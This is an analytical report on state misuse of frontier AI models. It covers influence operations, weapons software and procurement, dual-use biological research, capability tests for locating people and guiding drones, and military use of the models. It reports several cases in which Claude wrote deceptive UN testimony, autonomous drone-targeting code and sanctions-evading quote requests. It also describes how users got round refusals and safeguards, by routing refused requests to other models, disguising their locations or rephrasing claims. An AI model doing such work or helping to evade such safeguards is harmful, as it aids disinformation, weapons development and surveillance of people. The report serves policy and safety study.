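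The leaked documents also describe an earlier campaign by this network. In May 2024, Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a consultant for an American aid organisation, and allied media accused him of spying. According to the documents, Politology commissioned 39 articles about him. A court sentenced him to ten years in October 2025, and he was released on humanitarian grounds the following April. In the later operation, the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. Figueira's case shows how much that refusal could matter, although the user then switched to claims from anonymous sources.

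Anthropic rates the operation Category Four because the radio station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it. The rating is a little generous, because the operators already controlled the station, so its broadcasts were distribution rather than breakout. Independent outlets choosing to repeat the material would count as breakout, but the leaked documents describe Politology paying for coverage in 2024. Anthropic does not report how many people listened to the broadcasts.

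### The Emirati campaign at the United Nations

The campaign that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates targeted a much smaller audience. Its stated mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world. It also tried to deflect criticism of the Emirates' conduct in Sudan's civil war.

One user ran the work through a Claude persona called "Deadshot". The user managed about 300 fake social media accounts, profiled prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled files on UN human rights experts who had criticised the Emirates. The user also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one.

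For the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, Claude wrote testimony for two people to deliver as independent witnesses. Neither speech mentioned the Emirates, as the instructions required. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The more cautious statement is safer to rely on. An outsider with the drafts could settle the question by comparing them with recordings of the Council's public meetings. Anthropic cites no outside confirmation of who was behind the campaign.

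Anthropic put the campaign in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms. Under Nimmo's definition, that alone would make it Category Two, and Anthropic describes fake accounts posting near-identical graphics but no genuine users spreading them. Neither rating describes the UN work very well, because two convincing speeches to diplomats could matter more than 300 accounts but would rate very low on the scale.

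### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The requested plan included fake emails from foreign residents, complaints about the cost of living and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it, so the operators had evidently gone ahead without its help.

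OpenAI ties the user to Chinese law enforcement but gives no confidence level. Its investigators found a hashtag from the status report on several public websites, beside memes that matched the plan. They also checked older claims, including the user's description of spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had reported fake obituaries and gravestones for him in 2023. These matches make the user a credible source on what the operators did, but they are weaker evidence of who employed them. In another case, OpenAI found images that an earlier Chinese-origin operation had also shared, but judged the overlap too little to prove a connection.

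Hardly anyone saw the Takaichi campaign. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The wider programme also drew little engagement. According to the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI argues in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that anyone who measures Chinese operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". This is correct for harassment, because a threat only needs to reach its target. The user described operators posing as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and reported that some targets had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify those results, and the accounts of three people the user named as targets were still active at the end of November.

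### Why most operations reached few people

A model can write posts for a new fake account but cannot give it followers. OpenAI found a natural comparison in the Rybar case, where a user generated seven English posts from one prompt and six different accounts on X each published one. The most successful post got over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful got 57, from an account with 827 followers. Differences in wording may have mattered a little, but the accounts' existing audiences are a much better explanation for the gap.

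Publishing more text does not solve this problem. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got little visible response. Platforms also remove accounts. The Takaichi operators reported losing almost 200 in the first few days. Some of the numbers are low because Anthropic often detects and bans a user before the operation has had time to grow.

Some operators try to reach people through someone who already has an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States.

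Anthropic has high confidence that four Claude users supplied material to Russian state media, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti, which have their own audiences. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova who spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 parliamentary election. An employee of a state outlet used Claude to write captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

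The RT case had the widest genuine reach in Anthropic's report, but Claude did not create that reach. RT would have filled the same airtime without a model. Results varied even in this case, and one Telegram post that matched Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

### Replies from the governments named

Coverage of these cases includes few replies from the governments named. On the Takaichi plan, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes a response, apparently from the Chinese side, that begins "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned". The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, which summarizes Anthropic's September report and draws on Reuters, includes no replies from the governments it names.

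The closest thing to a Russian response on Bangui is a DW interview about other matters with the head of the Russian House there, a cultural centre for which the Claude user drafted talking points. He said he was first of all a "cultural ambassador for Russia" and admitted to occasional "disarmament missions" among armed groups for the country's president.

### Does a small office now do the work of a large one?

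Anthropic says that the unit behind the Chinese religious affairs operation has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. The company gives no headcounts or dates and does not explain how it knows this. Its detailed account of the case describes one operator and does not mention the earlier teams.

If the office produces 2,000 investigations in a month of 22 eight-hour days, one person working alone would have about five minutes for each, and a team of ten would have about 53 minutes. Either the office has more than one operator, or most of the investigations are short summaries that nobody checks carefully.

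The case of the Chinese ChatGPT user suggests, by contrast, that a security agency may add models to a large staff without cutting it. One report made the unverified claim that 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province alone, and others described similar teams elsewhere. These operators already had AI, since the user mentioned experiments with locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Nimmo calling the effort "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

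The Politology documents suggest another limit, which is that using AI to write articles may save an influence operation little money. The 39 articles about Figueira cost $22,750, or about $580 each, out of roughly $1.5 million that Politology spent on influence in the country between January and October 2024. If a model had written every article for free, Politology would have saved at most 1.5% of that spending, and probably less, because the payments probably covered publication as well as writing.

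The evidence for the claim is strongest for people who lacked a particular skill. The operator in the Syrian case needed an Arabic speaker and used Claude instead, and the consultant in Mali would probably have needed several engineers or much more time without it. A proper test for large bureaucracies would compare an office's staff numbers, finished files and errors in those files before and after it adopted a model.

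Staff numbers may also be the wrong measure, because an agency that can write a dossier in minutes might keep all its analysts and open files on people it used to ignore. The police academy student's list named ten private citizens, some of whom had apparently done no more than try to file a complaint.

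## Weapons design, procurement and biological research

Users in Yemen, Russia and China have used frontier models to write software for rockets and drones, draft a naval weapons proposal, rank air-defence targets and look for parts they could not buy because of sanctions. The models did engineering and office work that people would otherwise have done, but no weapon in service has been publicly traced to a model. The biological cases involve working scientists, and the evidence does not establish whether any of their research served a weapons programme.

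### Where software fits in a weapons programme

A weapons programme begins with requirements, such as what the weapon has to hit, from how far away and in what conditions. Engineers turn these into a design, write the control software and test the software in simulation. They then run it on the real electronics in a laboratory before firing or flying the complete weapon. If the tests go well, the customer certifies the weapon and a factory starts making it. Buyers look for parts throughout, and analysts study what rival countries are building.

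A language model works with text and code, so it can help with nearly everything before the first firing, and with working out afterwards what went wrong. Any simulation it writes is only as accurate as the measurements people give it. It can't make an engine or an explosive, and people still have to build the weapon, test it and decide whether the results are good enough.

The value of this help depends on what a programme lacks. A group with a good workshop but no programmers could gain a great deal, much more than one with good programmers but no supply of engines. Unlike hardware, a working guidance program costs nothing to copy into the next thousand weapons.

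### The rocket group in northern Yemen

Only one of the six weapons cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 included a live firing. In that case, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, a vehicle that manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Only the rocket was field-tested, and the test appears to have failed.

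The engineers used Claude in place of a software team. One copy wrote guidance code, a second did research and a third reviewed the first's code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but let others through. Claude clearly did a lot of programming, but because the test failed, there is no evidence that the code was good enough.

The link to the Houthis still rests on who controls the territory. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think they would rely on open sources for military technology. In that statement he defended the movement's competence but did not deny that any of its engineers had used Claude.

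Trevor Ball, an analyst at the consultancy Armament Research Services, told the Associated Press that the Houthis were nowhere near able to build hypersonic missiles. He said they already had Iranian-made anti-ship missiles that adjust course in flight, and probably wanted to depend less on Iranian shipments. The Houthis also already have missiles that can fly more than 2,000 km. If the group was Houthi, success would mostly have given it home-made versions of weapons it could already import. That would still matter to the Houthis' enemies, who have seized Iranian weapons on their way to Yemen. Ball was responding to Anthropic's account, so his comments do not confirm that the test took place.

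### The Russian drone swarm

The Russian freelancers called their project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". They wanted a swarm of attack drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They claimed to have state funding, which nobody has verified. Anthropic found that they had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. This makes the claim somewhat more believable, but university ties are common among engineers and do not show that the state ordered the work.

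Claude wrote and tested the code and saved it directly into the team's files. The team loaded some of it onto real circuit boards and connected them to a simulation, so the project was no longer purely virtual. Anthropic does not report any flight. The demonstration strike point was in Ukraine's Donetsk region, and the mission maps used front-line Ukrainian cities.

The work began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it stopped by August, so the team reached laboratory tests in less than four months. That is fast for a small group, but nobody knows how long the work would have taken without Claude, or whether the drones could have told friend from enemy in the field. A design that lets a weapon choose people as targets is alarming even if it works badly, because its mistakes could kill anyone nearby.

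### Chinese work on torpedoes and air defences

The user in the Chinese anti-torpedo project used Claude mainly to write documents. Claude drafted a specification for the system that aims and times the weapon, and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Over many drafts, the user told Claude to criticize the proposal as a hostile expert reviewer, then revised it in response. Claude also wrote parts of the control software and a plan for testing it, and used public information to compare the system with American ones.

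The user, whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer, hoped to win approval for the system, which would have led to certification and operational testing. There is no sign that the system reached those stages. The model shortened the writing and review, which take considerable time in any country's military procurement. A better-written proposal does not necessarily describe a better weapon, though, and the manufacturer's engineers would presumably have had to check the proposal's claims.

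In the air-defence project, a researcher used Claude to build working software with about 16 modules. It assesses an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts, ranks which to disable first, and assigns jamming aircraft over a campaign lasting several days. Partway through the project's 12 versions, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases and batteries of Patriot and Tien Kung air-defence missiles.

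The state link in this case is fairly strong. Account records and conversation content tied the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. But Anthropic published no sample of this evidence, and no outsider has confirmed it.

The Taiwan scenario is good evidence of the software's purpose but not of any decision to attack, since almost any Chinese researcher in this field would be expected to study Taiwan, much as an American one would study China. The program's rankings depend on its data about real radars and missiles, and Anthropic does not say how accurate those data were. There is also no evidence that any military unit used the program.

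China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report and opposed "smears against the country", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, which carries reporting by Reuters. The ministry did not address either case.

### Buying parts and studying a rival's weapon

In one of the two cases that did not involve weapons design, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and drafted requests for quotes in three languages that hid the end users' identities. The briefings it helped write for the manager's director openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

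Some orders cited contracts with Russian government or defence customers. For others, Anthropic could not confirm the customer, and the manager said that the sensors were for civilian biomedical work. One of the manager's projects was building a hospital for a National Guard unit. The link to the state is well supported for part of the business, but the military purpose of any particular item is less certain.

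Claude and several browser agents collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and entered them in the office's project software. A clerk could have done the same work more slowly. At least one order appears to have involved real goods, because the manager asked for help changing the recipient of a shipment described as already sent. Anthropic does not say whether any goods arrived.

The last case concerns directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with microwaves or lasers instead of a projectile. A user in China asked Claude about an American-type microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, days after the weapon was publicly disclosed. The user claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers.

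Claude used public sources to help a user produce a 23-page report on a foreign military's microwave programmes. The user wanted to identify a key component and its supplier, partly to develop countermeasures.

Anthropic infers a state link partly from the work's "state-grade tradecraft", such as its use of formal analytic methods. This is weak evidence by Anthropic's own standards, because it warns in its chapter on hacking that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. A model that has learned those analytic methods can also supply them to anyone. The intended readers are better evidence, because the briefings were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state security leaders.

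None of the six cases ended in a weapon that anyone is known to have used, though a success after the bans could still go unreported. In the four design cases, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so Claude mainly saved them engineering labour. Anthropic does not estimate the hours saved in any of the six cases. It has since introduced classifiers aimed at weapons work.

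### Testing how well models find people

On the day it published these cases, Anthropic released test results that better show what the models can do. The tests, reported in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), cover finding people and writing software for drones.

An intelligence analyst looking for someone may start by working out which online accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic tested how well AI models do this with 200 tasks built from invented social media posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind when the invented people hid their identities more carefully.

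Speed was the more striking result. A person would need two and a half hours just to read the roughly 37,000 words in a typical task, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial and sometimes repetitive, so the scores may not hold for real accounts, but the speed difference probably would.

Anthropic next tested how accurately models could locate 6,000 real photographs without searching the web. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, and it placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. In a 2024 study by Haas and colleagues, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from street images, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures and could look around within each scene. Models might also have seen some of the photographs in training,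 but results were similar for newer photographs.

A location estimate that is off by 37 km may be close enough to identify a city, but not to find a person. For anyone in hiding, the share of photographs placed within 1 km is more relevant. Kimi K3 placed 16.7% within that distance, almost as many as Claude Opus 5 (18.0%), although Kimi K3's median error was about twice as large.

In the third test, models estimated where 1,697 people lived from a week of each person's old Twitter posts. The best model had a median error of about 20 km. For 135 users, at least one of six models came within 1 km of home, but Anthropic attributed 23 of those results to luck. Of the remaining 112 users, 95 had named a street, a dormitory or a local venue, and 17 had left only indirect clues, such as slang or a bus line. The models therefore helped mainly by reading all the posts quickly and finding what people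 had already disclosed.

### Testing how well models engineer weapons

In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software for a simulated quadcopter, launched it, studied the results and tried again. In the main test, the quadcopter had to hit a vehicle that someone had marked in the first camera image. The model had 12 launches per trial, and every launch, including the early failures, counted towards its score. Other tests involved dropping an object on a target and flying to a destination with unreliable satellite navigation.

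| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the target, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop within 5 m of a still, marked target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
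| Drop within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |

The main test ran only five trials for each setting, so small gaps between models could easily be chance. On the parked vehicle, for example, Opus 5 scored 48 hits out of 60 and Mythos Preview scored 42. But the gap between the leading models and the weakest is much too large to be chance.

No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. When satellite navigation failed near the end of the route, Opus 5 still brought about a third of its flights to within 5 m of the destination, but every model failed when the signal instead gave a false position that drifted slowly. A competent opponent would try to create these conditions.

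Opus 5's results matter for policy because Anthropic sells the model to the public, while it restricts access to the Mythos models. Restricted release therefore did not prevent public access to the model that was best at weapons programming in these tests, and Anthropic has to rely on its classifiers to stop customers from using Opus 5 for that purpose.

Anthropic describes the scores as a floor, since the models worked without the internet or an engineer to correct them. This is reasonable for writing software but less convincing for building a weapon, because the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones and nothing had to work on actual hardware. Anthropic gives no human score for the drone tests and says it did not measure uplift directly. The tests therefore show which models are better at this work, but not how much a team of engineers would gain from them.

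### A drone that mistook a wall for a doorway

In August 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, published Drone-Bench, an earlier benchmark that has a human baseline and uses a real drone. The model has to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs divided the job into making a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them.

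Andon's staff set the baseline by writing software for each part with the help of coding agents. They were AI experts rather than full-time roboticists, so the baseline reflects a competent effort, not the best people can do. Andon then tested 15 models from three developers. It did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark, which reduces the risk that Anthropic trained its models for the test.

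Newer models generally did better. Claude Fable 5, the best model, beat the baseline on every part except making the map, where it reached about 47% of the baseline score. The improvement in newer models supports what Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Reuters in September, as quoted in Prothom Alo, that models had become better at drone and missile software over the previous year.

Fable 5's inability to make a map was enough to ruin the full flight. It followed a person more closely than Andon's own software did, but it could not get from room to room, and at one point it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic argues that complete flights will suddenly become possible once models can make the map.

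This is probably too optimistic about reliability. Fable 5 beat the baseline on four parts in the best of its ten runs, but on only three on average. A model that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the best of ten runs can look good even if the model usually fails. The chance of failure also grows with each part of a mission, as it does in a long cyberattack. If each of the five parts worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole flight would work only 59% of the time.

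The drone also flew slowly, through a single office with few people. A police force or an army would need it to work in crowds and bad weather. But Anthropic found that average performance trailed best performance by only about six months, so the unreliability may not last long.

### The biological cases

The five biological cases involve scientists whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. In general terms, they are:

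- a funding application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immunity, at a military research institute;
- a plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals;
- a funding application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, escape the immune system, at a laboratory associated with a state;
- the atlas of venom compounds, whose stated aim was new medicines;
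- the computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme.

Two of the cases show signs of laboratory work. In the chikungunya case, Claude later edited research outputs, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond the funding application. In the bird flu case, the labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic describes the bird flu plan as being at a very early stage, but also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. These descriptions are consistent if the group already had the virus for other research.

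In at least one other case, Claude contributed far more than the clerical help it gave in the bird flu case. Opus 5 drafted the entire orthopoxvirus funding application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. That would save an experienced scientist days or weeks of writing, but an application is only an early step towards a research result. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested novices, so it doesn't show how much experts gain.

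Anthropic claimed only that the research in these cases could support weapons development, and it says it does not regard the cases as evidence that Claude's help poses an imminent biological threat. News reports were less careful. Prothom Alo opened its article by saying that Anthropic had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons, and the Associated Press wrote of people researching how to make such weapons "more deadly".

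### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

A scientist weakening a virus for a vaccine has to learn what makes it dangerous, and a weapons scientist would want to know the same thing, so the two could ask a model identical questions. Research on toxins has the same overlap, since botulinum toxin has been both a candidate weapon and a treatment for migraine.

Researchers who answer honestly about the purpose of their work may still be wrong. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one who believed this had used an AI model, neither their requests nor their honest answers would have revealed the programme's aim, because they did not know it.

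Anthropic therefore looks at the context of the request, including the institution and any attempt to hide. Outside experts disagree about how much these signs mean. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, takes the harshest view. He argues in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or harm people. He is much less troubled by the orthopoxvirus proposal, which he sees as part of a long-established line of research, but he asks why the scientists behind both that proposal and the bird flu work hid.

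Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, gives a more cautious reading in Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?* (2026). He notes that all the pathogens occur naturally somewhere in the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes, including American ones, also study disease to protect soldiers. He thinks it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme.

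A simple answer to Wain-Hobson's question is that Anthropic blocks whole countries, so any scientist in one of them who wants to use Claude has to hide, whatever the research is for. An anonymous biosecurity expert told Gounder something similar: the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the help that American and European colleagues already had.

Disguising one's location is weak evidence of weapons work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 biologists in blocked countries use Claude and 10 of them work for a weapons programme. All 1,000 disguise their location, so the disguise does not distinguish the 10 from the rest. Suppose investigators also find a more telling sign, such as deliberately vague descriptions, in 80% of the weapons scientists and 20% of the others. They would flag 8 weapons scientists and 198 others, so about 96% of the people flagged would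 be innocent.

The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious than disguising a location, but a scientist might do it to protect unpublished work or to follow a secrecy rule. The chikungunya platform's developers sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and treated the refusals as a problem for their customers. That shows they were determined to get answers, as either a frustrated academic or a weapons scientist could be.

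Several signs together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. A developer can see some of this in a user's files, but governments and independent scholars are usually better placed to find the rest.

Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most powerful biological help only to users it has verified. Wain-Hobson would go further and ban anyone who will not identify themselves, since virologists sign their papers and grant proposals. Verification would make later investigation easier, but it would not solve the problem that Biopreparat illustrates, in which a real scientist at a real institute honestly describes the work but is mistaken about its purpose.

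## How armed forces and intelligence services use the models

Armed forces and intelligence services use language models to translate, summarise and draft, and increasingly to suggest what to do next. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, where a contract dispute led the Pentagon and its suppliers to describe their arrangements publicly. There is good evidence that the models have supported real operations, but very little about what commanders did with the models' output.

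### Where a model enters the work

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, gave the clearest list of military uses from a supplier. He wrote that the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The table describes in general terms how a model can fit into this kind of work, though practice varies between armed forces.

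| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Intercepted messages, reports, captured documents | Translations, summaries, links between people and places | An analyst judges what matters | A mistranslation, two people merged into one, a summary that omits a doubt |
| Proposing targets | Summaries, locations, the commander's priorities | A ranked list with reasons | A commander, usually with legal advice | An old location, or a persuasive reason for a weak match |
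| Drafting plans | Orders, maps, available forces | Several options and draft orders | The commander and staff | A false assumption, or a good option that the model left out |
| Logistics | Stock records, repair reports, schedules | Forecasts, requests for parts, completed forms | Supply officers | Bad records or wrong quantities |
| Cyber defence | Software code, network logs, alerts | Suspected flaws and intrusions, proposed fixes | Security staff | False alarms, missed intrusions, a fix that breaks something else |

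An error in the first step can carry through all the later ones. In a 2025 Associated Press investigation, an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine translation that confused the Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment. The people checking the translation missed the mistake at first. If one model summarises a faulty translation and another drafts a plan from the summary, the officer who approves the plan may never see the original message.

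Speed can weaken human control most when models propose targets. Suppose that three officers each work ten hours a day and together check 300 proposed targets, spending six minutes on each. If a model raises the number to 1,500, they have 72 seconds for each. Suppose also that 5% of the proposals are wrong, and that the officers catch 80% of the mistakes in six minutes but only 40% in 72 seconds. A fivefold increase in proposals would then raise the number of wrong targets approved each day fifteenfold, from 3 to 45, even though a person would still approve every strike.

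### How language models differ from Lavender

Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known AI targeting systems, and both are older than the military use of frontier models. Lavender rated people and Gospel recommended buildings. In a 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Lavender gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name. At that rate, the system would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

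A system of this kind turns a fixed set of data into a score. Engineers can test it on people whose status they already know and calculate its error rate. A language model, by contrast, accepts almost any text and writes an answer with reasons. An officer can ask it follow-up questions, but it may invent details, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. Its error rate also changes with the question and the documents, so a good result in one test is weak evidence that it will do well on the next task.

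The same language model can translate letters and rank targets, so a contract to supply one reveals much less about its use than a contract for a targeting system would. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American (*How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*) that commanders can come to rely on AI to choose targets even when people approve the list. This concern applies to both language models and targeting systems.

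### American contracts and operations

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It then announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. In May 2026 it reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks.

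Anthropic had already made Claude available on those networks in late 2024 through Palantir, a defence contractor, on a system cleared for information up to the "secret" level. In an order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". The court's account and Amodei's list leave no reasonable doubt about operational use, but neither identifies a specific operation.

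The evidence about particular operations comes from journalists. On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. Al Jazeera later made the same claim, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but Al Jazeera may have been repeating the Journal's report. The public does not know whether Claude helped to plan the raid, read intelligence or do something more routine.

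Axios reported that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid involved Claude, and that the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputed that the executive meant to express disapproval. The question suggests that Anthropic could not see what its model was doing on the classified network.

CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran even after contract talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei gave the report some indirect support on 5 March by promising to keep supplying the armed forces "in the middle of major combat operations", but he did not mention Iran or say what the models were used for. The Intercept (2026) reported that President Trump had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's tools, so continued use would not necessarily have defied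 his order to stop.

### Israel

The Associated Press investigation is also the best evidence of Israeli use of American language models. Its reporters reviewed internal company information and found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Officers used the technology to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which they could check against Israel's own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which had used the models through Microsoft's cloud.

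The increase shows how much more the military used these services, but it is weak evidence of how many targets depended on them. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people, but this is less reassuring because the company also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud.

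The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was training its own model on intercepted Arabic conversations. It is unclear whether analysts have used the finished model.

### China and Ukraine

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and government tenders. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. They trained the adapted model, ChatBIT, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small dataset by the standards of commercial models. Their paper did not show that any unit used it.

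By 2025 the army's interest had shifted to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claim is of limited value without a measure of how good the assessments were.

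A tender is stronger evidence of intent than a research paper, because an official has asked for a product and probably set aside money. But a tender does not show that a contractor delivered the product or that soldiers found it useful. A military laboratory can download DeepSeek's models without leaving a purchasing record.

Public evidence of Ukraine's use of frontier models is strongest for cyber defence. Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools against threats to civilian infrastructure, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. By contrast, Ukraine's partly autonomous drones depend mainly on software that recognises objects in camera images. This software can run on the drone without a large language model.

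### NATO's exercise with OpenAI

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to the cybersecurity models in its Daybreak programme. Staff can use them to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm flaws and test fixes.

OpenAI also supported the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. In a new part of the training, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Tucker's (2026) *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* dates this work to November. OpenAI said the organisers emphasised human oversight, but the announcement did not include the agents' success rates or how often people had to intervene.

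The company put NATO's wider use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. An agent may reread the same long file at every step, so this figure greatly overstates the amount of distinct material. If each step used 100,000 tokens, 300 billion tokens would cover three million steps a month, or about 100,000 a day. That would be substantial use for an alliance's central staff, but token counts do not measure whether security has improved.

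### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that the Pentagon asked in January 2026 to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, which Amodei said had never been part of its contracts with the Pentagon.

One exception was mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The other exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary but said that current models were too unreliable to control them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

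Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. A senior official told Axios that there was a large grey area around the exceptions and that negotiating individual uses with a company would be unworkable.

If both sides meant what they said, the exceptions would have stopped very little of what the Pentagon planned. They disagreed mainly about who would decide doubtful cases. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier questioning its plans in wartime, an argument Thayer (2026) made for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. But a promise to obey the law leaves the government free to do anything Congress has not yet prohibited, which was Amodei's point about purchased data.

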